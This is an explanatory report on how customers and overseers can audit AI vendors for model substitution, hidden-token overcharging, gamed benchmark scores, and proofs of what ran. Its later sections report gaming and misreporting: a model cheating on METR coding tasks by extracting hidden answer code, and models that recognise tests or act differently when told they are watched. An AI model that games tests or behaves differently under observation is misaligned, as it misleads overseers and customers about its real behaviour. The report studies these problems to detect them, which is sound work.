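The customer runs the published weights on a rented computer and calibrates the threshold on a separate set of its own requests. A customer that mostly sends contracts should calibrate on contracts, because the normal number of odd answers may differ between kinds of text. The threshold might come out at 5, as it did for long Qwen answers in the TokenRhythm study.

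The customer then scores the 200 answers. One answer has a total surprise of 90, compared with the 60 expected under the copy, and its variances add up to 81, so it scores (90 − 60)/√81, or 3.3. At a temperature of 0.85 the scores add up to slightly more than zero, so the customer moves to 0.87, where they add up to zero. The answer now scores 3.2, which still counts as odd. Eight of the 200 answers score above 3, and the limit is 5, so the vendor fails the audit. The audit doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate choice.

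The vendor would have passed with four odd answers, but so would 31% of vendors that substitute the previous release on 10% of requests. The customer could repeat the audit on another 200 requests and flag the vendor if it fails either time. If the two results are independent, that raises the power to 1 − 0.31², or 90%, but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate. A single audit of 400 requests, with the threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate at about 5%, has a power of 93%, so pooling the requests is better when they all come from the same period.

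The audit rate of about 1% a month in the running example is based on this power of 0.69. If the customer could use only short answers, the power would be 0.33 and the required rate would double to about 2%. If the vendor were using the developer platform's version of the substitute, no rate of long-answer audits would deter it.

### When the weights are private

To check a relay that sells a proprietary model, Fang and colleagues use the obscure questions described earlier. Common facts don't separate models, because most models know them. If a fact is too obscure, the model guesses differently each time. Questions between these extremes work because a model answers them consistently, though sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. In a test of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, and the other models matched those answers 44%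 to 79% of the time.

The auditor first asks the developer's endpoint to propose factual questions with numerical answers, such as boiling points and chromosome counts. The auditor then asks each question again with different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

To allow for the reference's own inconsistency, the auditor asks it the questions again and counts the changed answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three of 224 answers changed (1.3%). The true rate could be higher, so the auditor uses a 99% upper limit of about 4.4%.

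The auditor then asks the relay the same 224 questions. If 4.4% of its answers differ from the reference on average, there is a 7% chance of 15 or more differences and a 4% chance of 16 or more, so the auditor flags the relay if it finds 16 or more differences. In the group's field study, one relay differed on 13.4% of the questions and was flagged, and another differed on 5.4% and passed.

The group ran this test on 16 models. It caught all 155 economically relevant substitutions, meaning those where the substitute was in the same price tier as the promised model or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. However, in every substitution tested, the substitute answered all the questions. If a substitute disagrees with the reference on half the questions but answers only 10% of the questions, the expected difference is about 6%, or 14 questions, and the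 relay would probably pass.

To detect partial substitution, the group sends the questions in batches, asks them twice, and checks whether the relay's answers differ from the stored ones more than chance allows. It simulated this test on eight pairs of models by replaying stored answers. For the test to reach 95% power, the substitute had to answer between 15% and 55% of the requests, depending on the pair. The simulation assumed that the relay chose which batches to substitute at random.

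In the field, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven sold Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study. It flagged none selling GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. That pattern fits a profit motive, since substituting a cheaper model saves the most when the advertised model is expensive. But the researchers could not see which models the relays were running.

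The same method can show whether a developer has changed its own service. In September 2026 the group repeated its March questions on 11 endpoints. Ten still gave consistent answers, but the rate at which GLM-5 disagreed with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. This result can't show whether the March version was the promised model, but it gives a customer a reason to ask what changed.

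Wang and colleagues instead compare which tools the models call, such as programs that send an email or book a meeting. They offer each model several tools that do the same job and have matching descriptions but different names, list them in random order, and record which one it picks. They repeat this 50 times for each of 20 tasks. For each tool, they calculate its share of the calls, then add up the squared differences between the vendor's shares and the reference's. They shuffle the vendor and reference labels, as in model equality testing, to see how large that total gets by chance.

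The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised 1 false alarm in the 15 hidden-prompt trials. It also works when the service returns only the tool call and no text. It is weak at detecting partial substitution, and missed GPT-4o-mini answering half the requests meant for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini answering 60% of those meant for GPT-5.4. A vendor could also easily notice the test, because it repeats 20 tasks 50 times each. A small model trained to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 tasks passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, so auditors should write fresh tasks.

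### The tests side by side

| Test | Reference it needs | Size of one audit | False alarms with varied settings | Partial substitution | Who ran the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Weights or endpoint | 100 to 1,250 requests | 10 of 15; 29 of 30 | Chance level at 20% | Cai and colleagues, a university, for power; rival developers for false alarms |
| Rank test | Weights | 100 requests | 8 of 15 | No power at 10% after calibration | Zhu and colleagues, universities; rival developers for the figures here |
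| Odd-answer count | Weights | 200 requests, at most $0.16 plus a few minutes of computing | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | Power of 0.33 to 1.00 at 10%; one substitute missed in long answers | *API-TAIL*, a company |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | Endpoint | About 100 to 700 questions, at most $0.67 | 0 of 30 | 95% power at 15% to 55% | Fang and colleagues, universities |
| Tool calls | Weights or endpoint | 1,000 requests, under $1 | 1 of 15 | Misses 50% | Wang and colleagues, a research centre |

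The $0.67 excludes the one-off cost of preparing the questions.

The best result for each of the three newest tests comes from its inventors. TokenRhythm is a company testing a method it promotes, so it has a commercial reason to want the method to look good. The academic groups also have an interest in their tests looking good, though a weaker one. Until someone independent runs all five tests on the same endpoints, the table is more useful for choosing a test to try than for ranking the five.

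For a model with public weights, the odd-answer count looks like the best choice, because it is the only test with measured power to detect 10% substitution at that number of requests. For a proprietary model sold through a relay, the knowledge-boundary questions are cheap and rarely flag honest vendors. An auditor who suspects a system prompt rather than a substitute model can add the tool-call test, which is less sensitive to prompts.

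None of the five tests reliably detects a modest drop in precision. Fang and colleagues' test flagged none of the nine reduced-precision services they tried, the tool-call test flagged neither 8-bit model, and TokenRhythm counts reduced-precision copies as legitimate. If the contract promises full precision, the customer needs other evidence to enforce it.

### Tokens the customer cannot see

A vendor that serves the right model can still overcharge for it. If the developer has published the program that splits text into tokens, the customer can recount the visible tokens. Wang and colleagues did this for the prompts they sent to 75 endpoints. At 44% of them, the reported count differed from the official one, and it was sometimes lower. Nine endpoints always reported between 1 and 25 tokens too many, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The check costs almost nothing, and an auditor can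 also use it to identify endpoints that are likely to set off false alarms in the text-based tests.

Hidden reasoning leaves a much larger gap in what the customer can check. OpenAI's documentation says that it is billed as output. In an example request in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the reasoning came to 2,624 tokens, and the customer has only the vendor's report of that number.

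Vendors have a legitimate reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could learn from it, but hiding it also makes it easy to pad the token count. If the visible answer to that request had 500 tokens, 84% of the output charge would be for text the customer never saw. Adding 20% to the hidden count would raise the charge by about 17%. On a $100,000 monthly bill with the same make-up, that is $16,800, or four times what the vendor in the running example saves by sending 10% of requests to a cheaper model. Padding takes no extra computing and doesn't change the answers. Deterring it would take perfect audits in 2.8% of months.

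A vendor can inflate the bill by reporting more tokens than the model produced, or by having the model produce useless ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) also covers *call inflation* in AI agents, where a single request can set off many hidden calls. A vendor can even inflate the token count for visible text. It could count "overcharging" as one token or as two, "over" and "charging", and the customer would see the same word either way.

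### Auditing the bill

Researchers have proposed several audits of hidden tokens, and most need either the vendor's cooperation or data that the vendor controls.

*CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third-party auditor. The vendor computes a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints into a *hash tree*, a structure whose single top value would change if anyone altered an entry below it. The auditor can then check the number of tokens without publishing the reasoning. It also compares the fingerprints with the answer to catch filler unrelated to the question. In the best case, the method caught 94.7% of inflated counts. It shows that the tokens exist and look relevant, but a vendor might still pad the reasoning with relevant text that takes little compute to generate.

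*Predicting the length* needs less cooperation from the vendor. The auditor estimates how much reasoning each request should have taken and compares that with the bill. Errors in the estimates average out over many requests. If individual estimates are typically off by 30%, the average over 1,000 independent requests is off by about 1%, so steady padding of 5% would show. This works only if the estimates are right on average, and for a proprietary model the auditor has to learn to make them from the vendor's own figures. If the vendor had always padded by 5%, the estimates would be too high by the same amount and the padding would go undetected.

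*Token Inflation* (2026) describes attacks on such audits. A vendor can defeat length prediction by rewriting answers, inserting particular trigger tokens or supplying misleading training data. Another audit keeps a running statistical account of the evidence against the vendor. Under this audit, a vendor could still inflate the total by 50.85% by over-reporting on some requests and under-reporting on others, even though the customer could read the full reasoning. The paper attributes these failures to auditors' evidence being unable to establish what they want to verify. They would need evidence of the computing itself, which the vendor would have to supply.

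*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents an audit for detecting vendors that make a model produce more text than the request needs. The audit uses only the model's responses. The customer also pushes the model to write at length and checks how the response changes. An ordinary model should write noticeably more, while one the vendor has already pushed should barely change because it has little room to write more. The paper reports trials on four open models, followed by an audit of 15 commercial services, seven of which showed behaviour consistent with inflated output. A naturally long-winded model might give the same result, so the findings justify further investigation of those seven services but don't prove that their vendors inflate output.

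Changing how vendors charge can remove part of the problem. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats the customer and vendor as a principal and an agent, meaning that the vendor acts for the customer and knows more. A vendor that charges by the token earns more by reporting that it split the same text into more tokens. The paper proves that a price removes this incentive only if it is proportional to the number of characters, which the customer can count. The vendor's margin would then vary from token to token, but it could set the price per character to keep its average margin the same. The proof deals with how vendors split text, so it doesn't help with hidden reasoning, whose characters the customer can't count.

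Relays can also overcharge by altering the token count that the original vendor reports. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes that the original vendor digitally sign a receipt for each request. An auditor can then match each charge to a receipt and to the customer's signed authorisation. In tests on five models, this added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, plus 12 to 14 milliseconds to settle the charge, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. A receipt can prove that the relay passed on the vendor's count unchanged, but not that the vendor counted honestly.

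## Finding out whether published test scores were gamed

Customers usually see a vendor's test scores long before they see any of its model's answers. A published score comes from an announced audit, and the vendor sets some of its terms. The vendor knows when the test will happen and often knows the questions. It may also choose which version of the model to enter, how many attempts to make, and which software and settings to use. A score can therefore be accurate for the model tested but too high for the product on sale.

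A vendor can raise its score in four main ways.

| How the vendor raises the score | What an outsider may notice |
|---|---|
| Enters a version that it does not sell | The customer's endpoint scores lower on the same questions with the same settings |
| Makes many attempts and reports the best | The score falls on a repeat, by about as much as luck could explain |
| Trains the model on the test | The score holds on the old questions and falls on new ones that are equally hard |
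| Chooses a favourable test set-up | The score moves with the software, settings or marking rules while the model stays the same |

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs a leaderboard that the AI industry watches closely. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

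In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in an announcement that Willison reproduces. That score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

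LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the special version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the special version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the drop in quality, since many models on the leaderboard are only a few points apart.

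In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to win votes. LMArena changed its policy as a result. Meta's announcement had included the words "experimental chat version", and the entry's name had included "Experimental". But readers could see why those words mattered only if they knew that the downloadable model was a different one.

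Meta denied a different accusation, that its leaders had suggested mixing test questions into the last stage of training. The claim came from an anonymous post, and Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* treats it as a rumour. Al-Dahle replied that it was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because other companies' services needed several days to get the new models running properly.

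In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, and that Mark Zuckerberg was upset and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently claimed to have had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms to start his own company. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions. The evidence about the LMArena entry is therefore strong, but the claim about other benchmarks depends on these later accounts.

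### Reporting the best of many attempts

A vendor can get a flattering score without a special version by entering many ordinary ones and publishing only the highest result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this on LMArena. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, recording which models took part and how the models answered questions about their identity. This let them link models with made-up names to their developers.

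*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, making 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The abstract of the conference version keeps the count of 27 but attributes it to "one provider" rather than Meta. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

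Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning luck typically moves it by about 10 points.

1. Any one score has about a 97.7% chance of landing no more than 20 points above the true value.
2. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 54%. So there is a 46% chance that at least one variant scores more than 20 points too high.
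3. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the best of the 27 scores is about 20 points too high.

The average excess is about 6 points with 2 variants, 15 with 10, 20 with 27 and 22 with 50. A vendor therefore gets most of the benefit from its first 10 variants.

A standard error of 10 is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two. They also entered two variants of a larger model. The variants had done about equally well in internal tests but scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

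LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena points out that the error margins for the identical models overlap, so their scores are consistent. That is correct, but a vendor that publishes only the 1069 score still benefits from luck. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, under a policy it has published since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. It says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but that is hard to reconcile with the Maverick entry.

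The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The text of the paper gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and its summary gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena replies that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

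Luck alone would produce a figure close to LMArena's. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is roughly 350 divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The excess shrinks as new votes come in, so a variant that wins on 2,000 votes and collects another 2,000 after its release loses half of it.

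Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores also vary by about 10 points, the best of 27 will lead the average variant by about 28 points. Half of that lead is luck, and half is a real advantage with voters. LMArena argues that finding the better model is good, which is true if the vendor then sells that model. But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from longer answers and more emoticons.

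### Training on the test

Training a model on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, can raise its score without making it much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Gains on other tasks were limited.

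LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge and so can't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard results correlate 98.6% with Arena scores. But that correlation comes from models in general and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

Private testing and training on the test can reinforce each other, because a developer can keep the prompts sent to its models. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one model variant to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

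Training on real users' prompts is ordinary practice, and test questions can also enter the training data by accident when people post them online. Either way, the customer has less reason to expect the score to carry over to its own work.

### How far the set-up can move a score

A test of an AI model also tests the *harness*, the software that gives the model its task and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The results for three of the levels are below, with the cost of each run.

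| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they fit in the model's memory. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing developers because every model gets the same simple interface.

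OpenAI had argued for the other approach before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the same two features switched on. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI uses both features in its own products and says that tests should match real use. It had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later also showed a large effect.

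Both of Astra's scores are legitimate because ARC Prize publishes and labels them separately. But it was misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says this comparison spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a big improvement over Sol's 7.8%. A customer choosing a model should look at the score from the harness closest to the one it will use.

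Marking rules can also affect a score. When Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", the rating of Meta's smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43. The larger model, Maverick, gained only one point, according to The Decoder.

Scoring a test is especially difficult when the model cheats. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.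 METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gave a figure beyond the range the tasks can measure. A vendor that published only the largest number would be claiming about 24 times what METR's usual rule supports. METR also says that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and that this didn't change its conclusions.

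### Models that notice tests

An honest vendor that enters the right model once, with ordinary settings, can still publish a score that overstates how well the model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to measure how well 12 models recognise tests. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test.

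They summarise the answers with a statistic called *AUROC*. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 for transcripts in which the model worked as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their figures can't be compared to find a trend.

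The choice of transcripts affects these results. Every model that Li and colleagues tested, Claude or not, tended to rate conversations involving Claude as more like real use. The researchers traced 11.25% of the variation in the ratings to which model had written the transcript, and adjusted the scores to reduce the effect.

If a model changed its behaviour according to its guesses about whether it was being tested, the largest gap it could create between tested and untested behaviour would be at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). That is 31 percentage points at an AUROC of 0.76 and 53 at 0.89. These figures come from models that were asked to judge complete transcripts. A model in the middle of a task has seen less of the conversation and may never consider whether it is a test.

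Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But telling a model that somebody is watching can have a large effect. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten models, mostly older or smaller ones. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which a rule they had to follow conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Depending on the model, they followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when a cue suggested they were being monitored than when it suggested they were not.

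Training may make a model more likely to notice that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures could understate how often the model noticed, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Noticing a test can raise or lower a model's score. The score might fall if the model behaves worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters, or if it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

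*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (roughly, whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Customers should be similarly cautious about safety scores from tests that are easy to recognise. A two-arm audit misses this problem, so they can reword the test questions as ordinary requests and see whether the results change.

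### Checking a score before relying on it

The easiest check is to compare the exact version named beside the published score with the dated version in the contract, which should match. In the Maverick case, this would have raised a question immediately, because the leaderboard entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

The customer can then rerun the test on its own endpoint, through an ordinary account and with the vendor's published settings. Suppose a vendor reports 90% on a test of 500 questions and the customer gets 84%. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 6. Even if the vendor had reported the best of 27 runs, luck would account for only about 3 of the 6 points. The customer should repeat the test with the settings it will use in practice, and ask the vendor to explain any remaining difference. A full rerun can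 be expensive (ARC Prize's bills were $17,000 to $50,000), but a random sample of the questions is often enough.

Rerunning the test won't reveal whether the vendor trained on it, because the model behind the customer's endpoint would have learned the same answers. The customer needs questions the vendor has never seen, either new ones or ones the test's owner keeps private. These may be harder than the published questions, so a lower score on them proves little by itself. To check whether they are harder, the customer can give both sets to a second model whose training ended before the test came out.

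| | Old questions | Rewritten questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Older model | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

In this invented example, the rewritten questions seem to be about 2 points harder. The remaining 10 points of the drop in score suggest that the vendor's model had learned the old questions. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of that 10-point figure is nearly 4 points, so the evidence is fairly strong. With 100 questions in each set, it would be about 8 points, and the customer couldn't conclude much.

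Finally, the customer should ask how many attempts the vendor made to get the score, counting every variant, rerun and set-up. For 27 attempts, the customer can subtract about two standard errors from the best result, though this is a harsh correction if some variants really were better than others. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. With three equally good variants and a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be only about 8 points too high.

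LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the developer's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A developer that tests exactly ten would avoid the label and could still gain about 15 points by luck if each score had a standard error of about 10 points. LMArena could check a vendor's count against its own record of entries, but when a vendor runs a test on its own computers, only its staff and records can show how many attempts it made.

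## Getting evidence from inside the vendor

A customer can't work out several things from a model's answers, including the number of attempts behind a benchmark score, modest drops in precision, hidden reasoning tokens, misuse of customer data and neglected safety work.

Some technical methods use the vendor's own machines to produce proof of what they ran, which helps an overseer check precision, routing and token counts. To check training data and safety work, the overseer needs either people who can read the vendor's records and question its staff, or employees who come forward.

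### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it loaded. Producing and checking that statement is called *attestation*. For a model on Nvidia's B200 chips and Intel processors, a combination that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe, it could work like this:

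1. The vendor publishes the code of its serving software and a *hash* of the model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit.
2. The vendor starts the software in a sealed virtual machine. The Intel processor measures the software as it loads, which means that it computes a hash of it.
3. The Intel processor signs this measurement with a key that traces back to Intel. The Nvidia chip signs a report on its own state with a key that traces back to Nvidia.
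4. The customer's program requests both reports, checks the signatures, and compares the measurement with the hash of the published code.
5. The customer sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed machine, so the vendor can't read them on the way and divert some to a cheaper model.

The measurement covers the software present at launch, but the weights usually load later. That software therefore has to hash the weights and refuse any that don't match the expected hash. If the vendor keeps the software secret, the customer can verify the signature on the measurement but can't tell what software it represents.

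Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on one Nvidia H100 chip, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on one to eight of the newer B200s.

| Set-up | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One H100, one request at a time (2025) | 15% |
| One H100, 64 requests at a time (2025) | 3% |
| One B200, unmodified serving software (2026) | 35% to 39% |
| One B200, adapted software (2026) | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, adapted software (2026) | About 1.5% |
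| Eight B200s, adapted software (2026) | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight B200s (2026) | 10% to 13% |

In sealed mode, the chips calculate as fast as before, but everything they send each other and every instruction they receive must be encrypted. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, sending one instruction to the chip took 15.7 microseconds in sealed mode and 3.45 otherwise. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, so each step took 2.4 times as long. When they sent the instructions in one bundle, the slowdown fell to 4%.

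Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, although they note that Nvidia reports a similar one. They did not test whether the sealed area resists attack, and they left out the time attestation takes.

The vendor in the running example spends $50,000 a month running the customer's model. A 3% loss of speed would add about $1,500, and a 35% loss about $27,000. The customer loses $8,000 a month if the vendor substitutes a cheaper model on 10% of requests, so the customer could reasonably offer to pay the $1,500. Random audits cost this customer only $5 a month, so attestation makes most sense where audits work badly, such as when the customer is too locked in to leave or the vendor makes a promise about precision that no outside test can check.

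Attestation moves the customer's trust from the vendor to the chip makers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the customer then depends on the makers' master keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through its timing or power use. The paper adds that the method is tied to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

A matching hash also shows only that the vendor is using the same weights as before. A customer of a downloadable model can compare the vendor's hash with a hash of its own copy. With a proprietary model, the only hash comes from the vendor, and the customer can't tell which weights it came from. An overseer could test the model on the vendor's premises and publish the hash of the version it tested. Customers could then check that they were getting that version, which readers of the LMArena leaderboard couldn't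 do for Llama 4 Maverick.

The vendor has to agree to all this, and Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle. A vendor could also attest only one expensive service and do as it likes on the others.

### Re-running requests on a trusted copy

An auditor who holds the model's weights can check a vendor's past answers by running the same requests again. Requiring an exact match doesn't work, partly because a computer's rounding depends on which other requests it is handling at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same request, run 1,000 times on the same software with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

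The method allows for that rounding but removes the deliberate randomness. A model scores every possible next token, then the serving software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise.

Suppose the model scores "large" at 5.0 and "big" at 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to "large" and 0.9 to "big". The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the answer should contain "big". If the vendor's answer contains "large" instead, the auditor records a mismatch of 0.3. Rounding can change which word scores higher when the totals are this close, so an honest vendor will have some small mismatches. The auditor averages the mismatches over many tokens and compares the result with the average from trusted machines.

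In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of an honest vendor's tokens exactly matched the auditor's. The method could almost perfectly distinguish a copy of the model stored in 4 bits per number from the original within 300 tokens, or about a page of text. On a small Llama model, it also detected reduced precision in the model's working memory within a few thousand tokens.

The method adds no work for the vendor. The auditor's work is fairly light too, because reading a finished answer in one pass is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

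An auditor can also use this method on a random sample of old requests. If a vendor substitutes on 10% of requests, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. That is far fewer than the 200 or 400 requests that the odd-answer count needs, but it is enough only if each answer is long enough to judge by itself. A 1% false-alarm rate per answer would still give an honest vendor a 25% chance of at least one flag among the 29, so the auditor would have to bring the rate per answer below about 0.2% to keep the overall rate at 5%.

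Results are weaker when the auditor and the vendor use different chips. For a larger Qwen model, ordinary differences between two types of Nvidia chip made it hard to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1.

The vendor must also fix the seed before it answers. Otherwise it could try many seeds and report whichever best fitted the cheap model's answer. If a vendor offers no seed, the auditor can send requests with the randomness switched off. This already works with any downloadable model, although such requests may stand out if the customer normally leaves the randomness on.

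A related approach has the vendor send a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could detect the 4-bit copy from two tokens. But a vendor could write the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the promised model, and send valid fingerprints. It would still save money, because processing existing text costs less than generating it.

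The auditor needs the weights, so only the vendor or an overseer working inside it could re-run a proprietary model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also notes that the checker in a similar method needs a lot of memory on specialised chips.

The overseer can at least make sure that the vendor doesn't choose what gets checked. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a design for networks of computers that don't trust each other. Each computer commits to its results by publishing a hash of them before a random draw decides which parts to check. The computers also can't tell a checking task from a customer's request. A vendor could similarly publish a hash of each day's logs, and the overseer could then pick requests at random to re-run.

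### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A vendor would publish a commitment to its model's weights, which binds it to those weights without disclosing them, and attach a proof to each answer. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without having a copy of the model or trusting a chip maker.

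The main objection has been how long the proofs take. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days, which assumes a separate pass for every token. The comparison in *Sable* (2026) gives a figure for zkLLM that works out to 803 seconds for about 2,000 tokens together. A vendor that waited until the answer was finished and proved it all at once would need about 13 minutes.

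Newer systems are faster. Based on the figures in *Sable*, its system would need roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of the improvement comes from a better chip, and the current version does not hide the weights, so it would be no use for a proprietary model. FlashProve does hide them, and its proving time per active parameter is similar. Song, whose system builds on the same idea, estimates that FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a server with eight chips takes just to read the same text.

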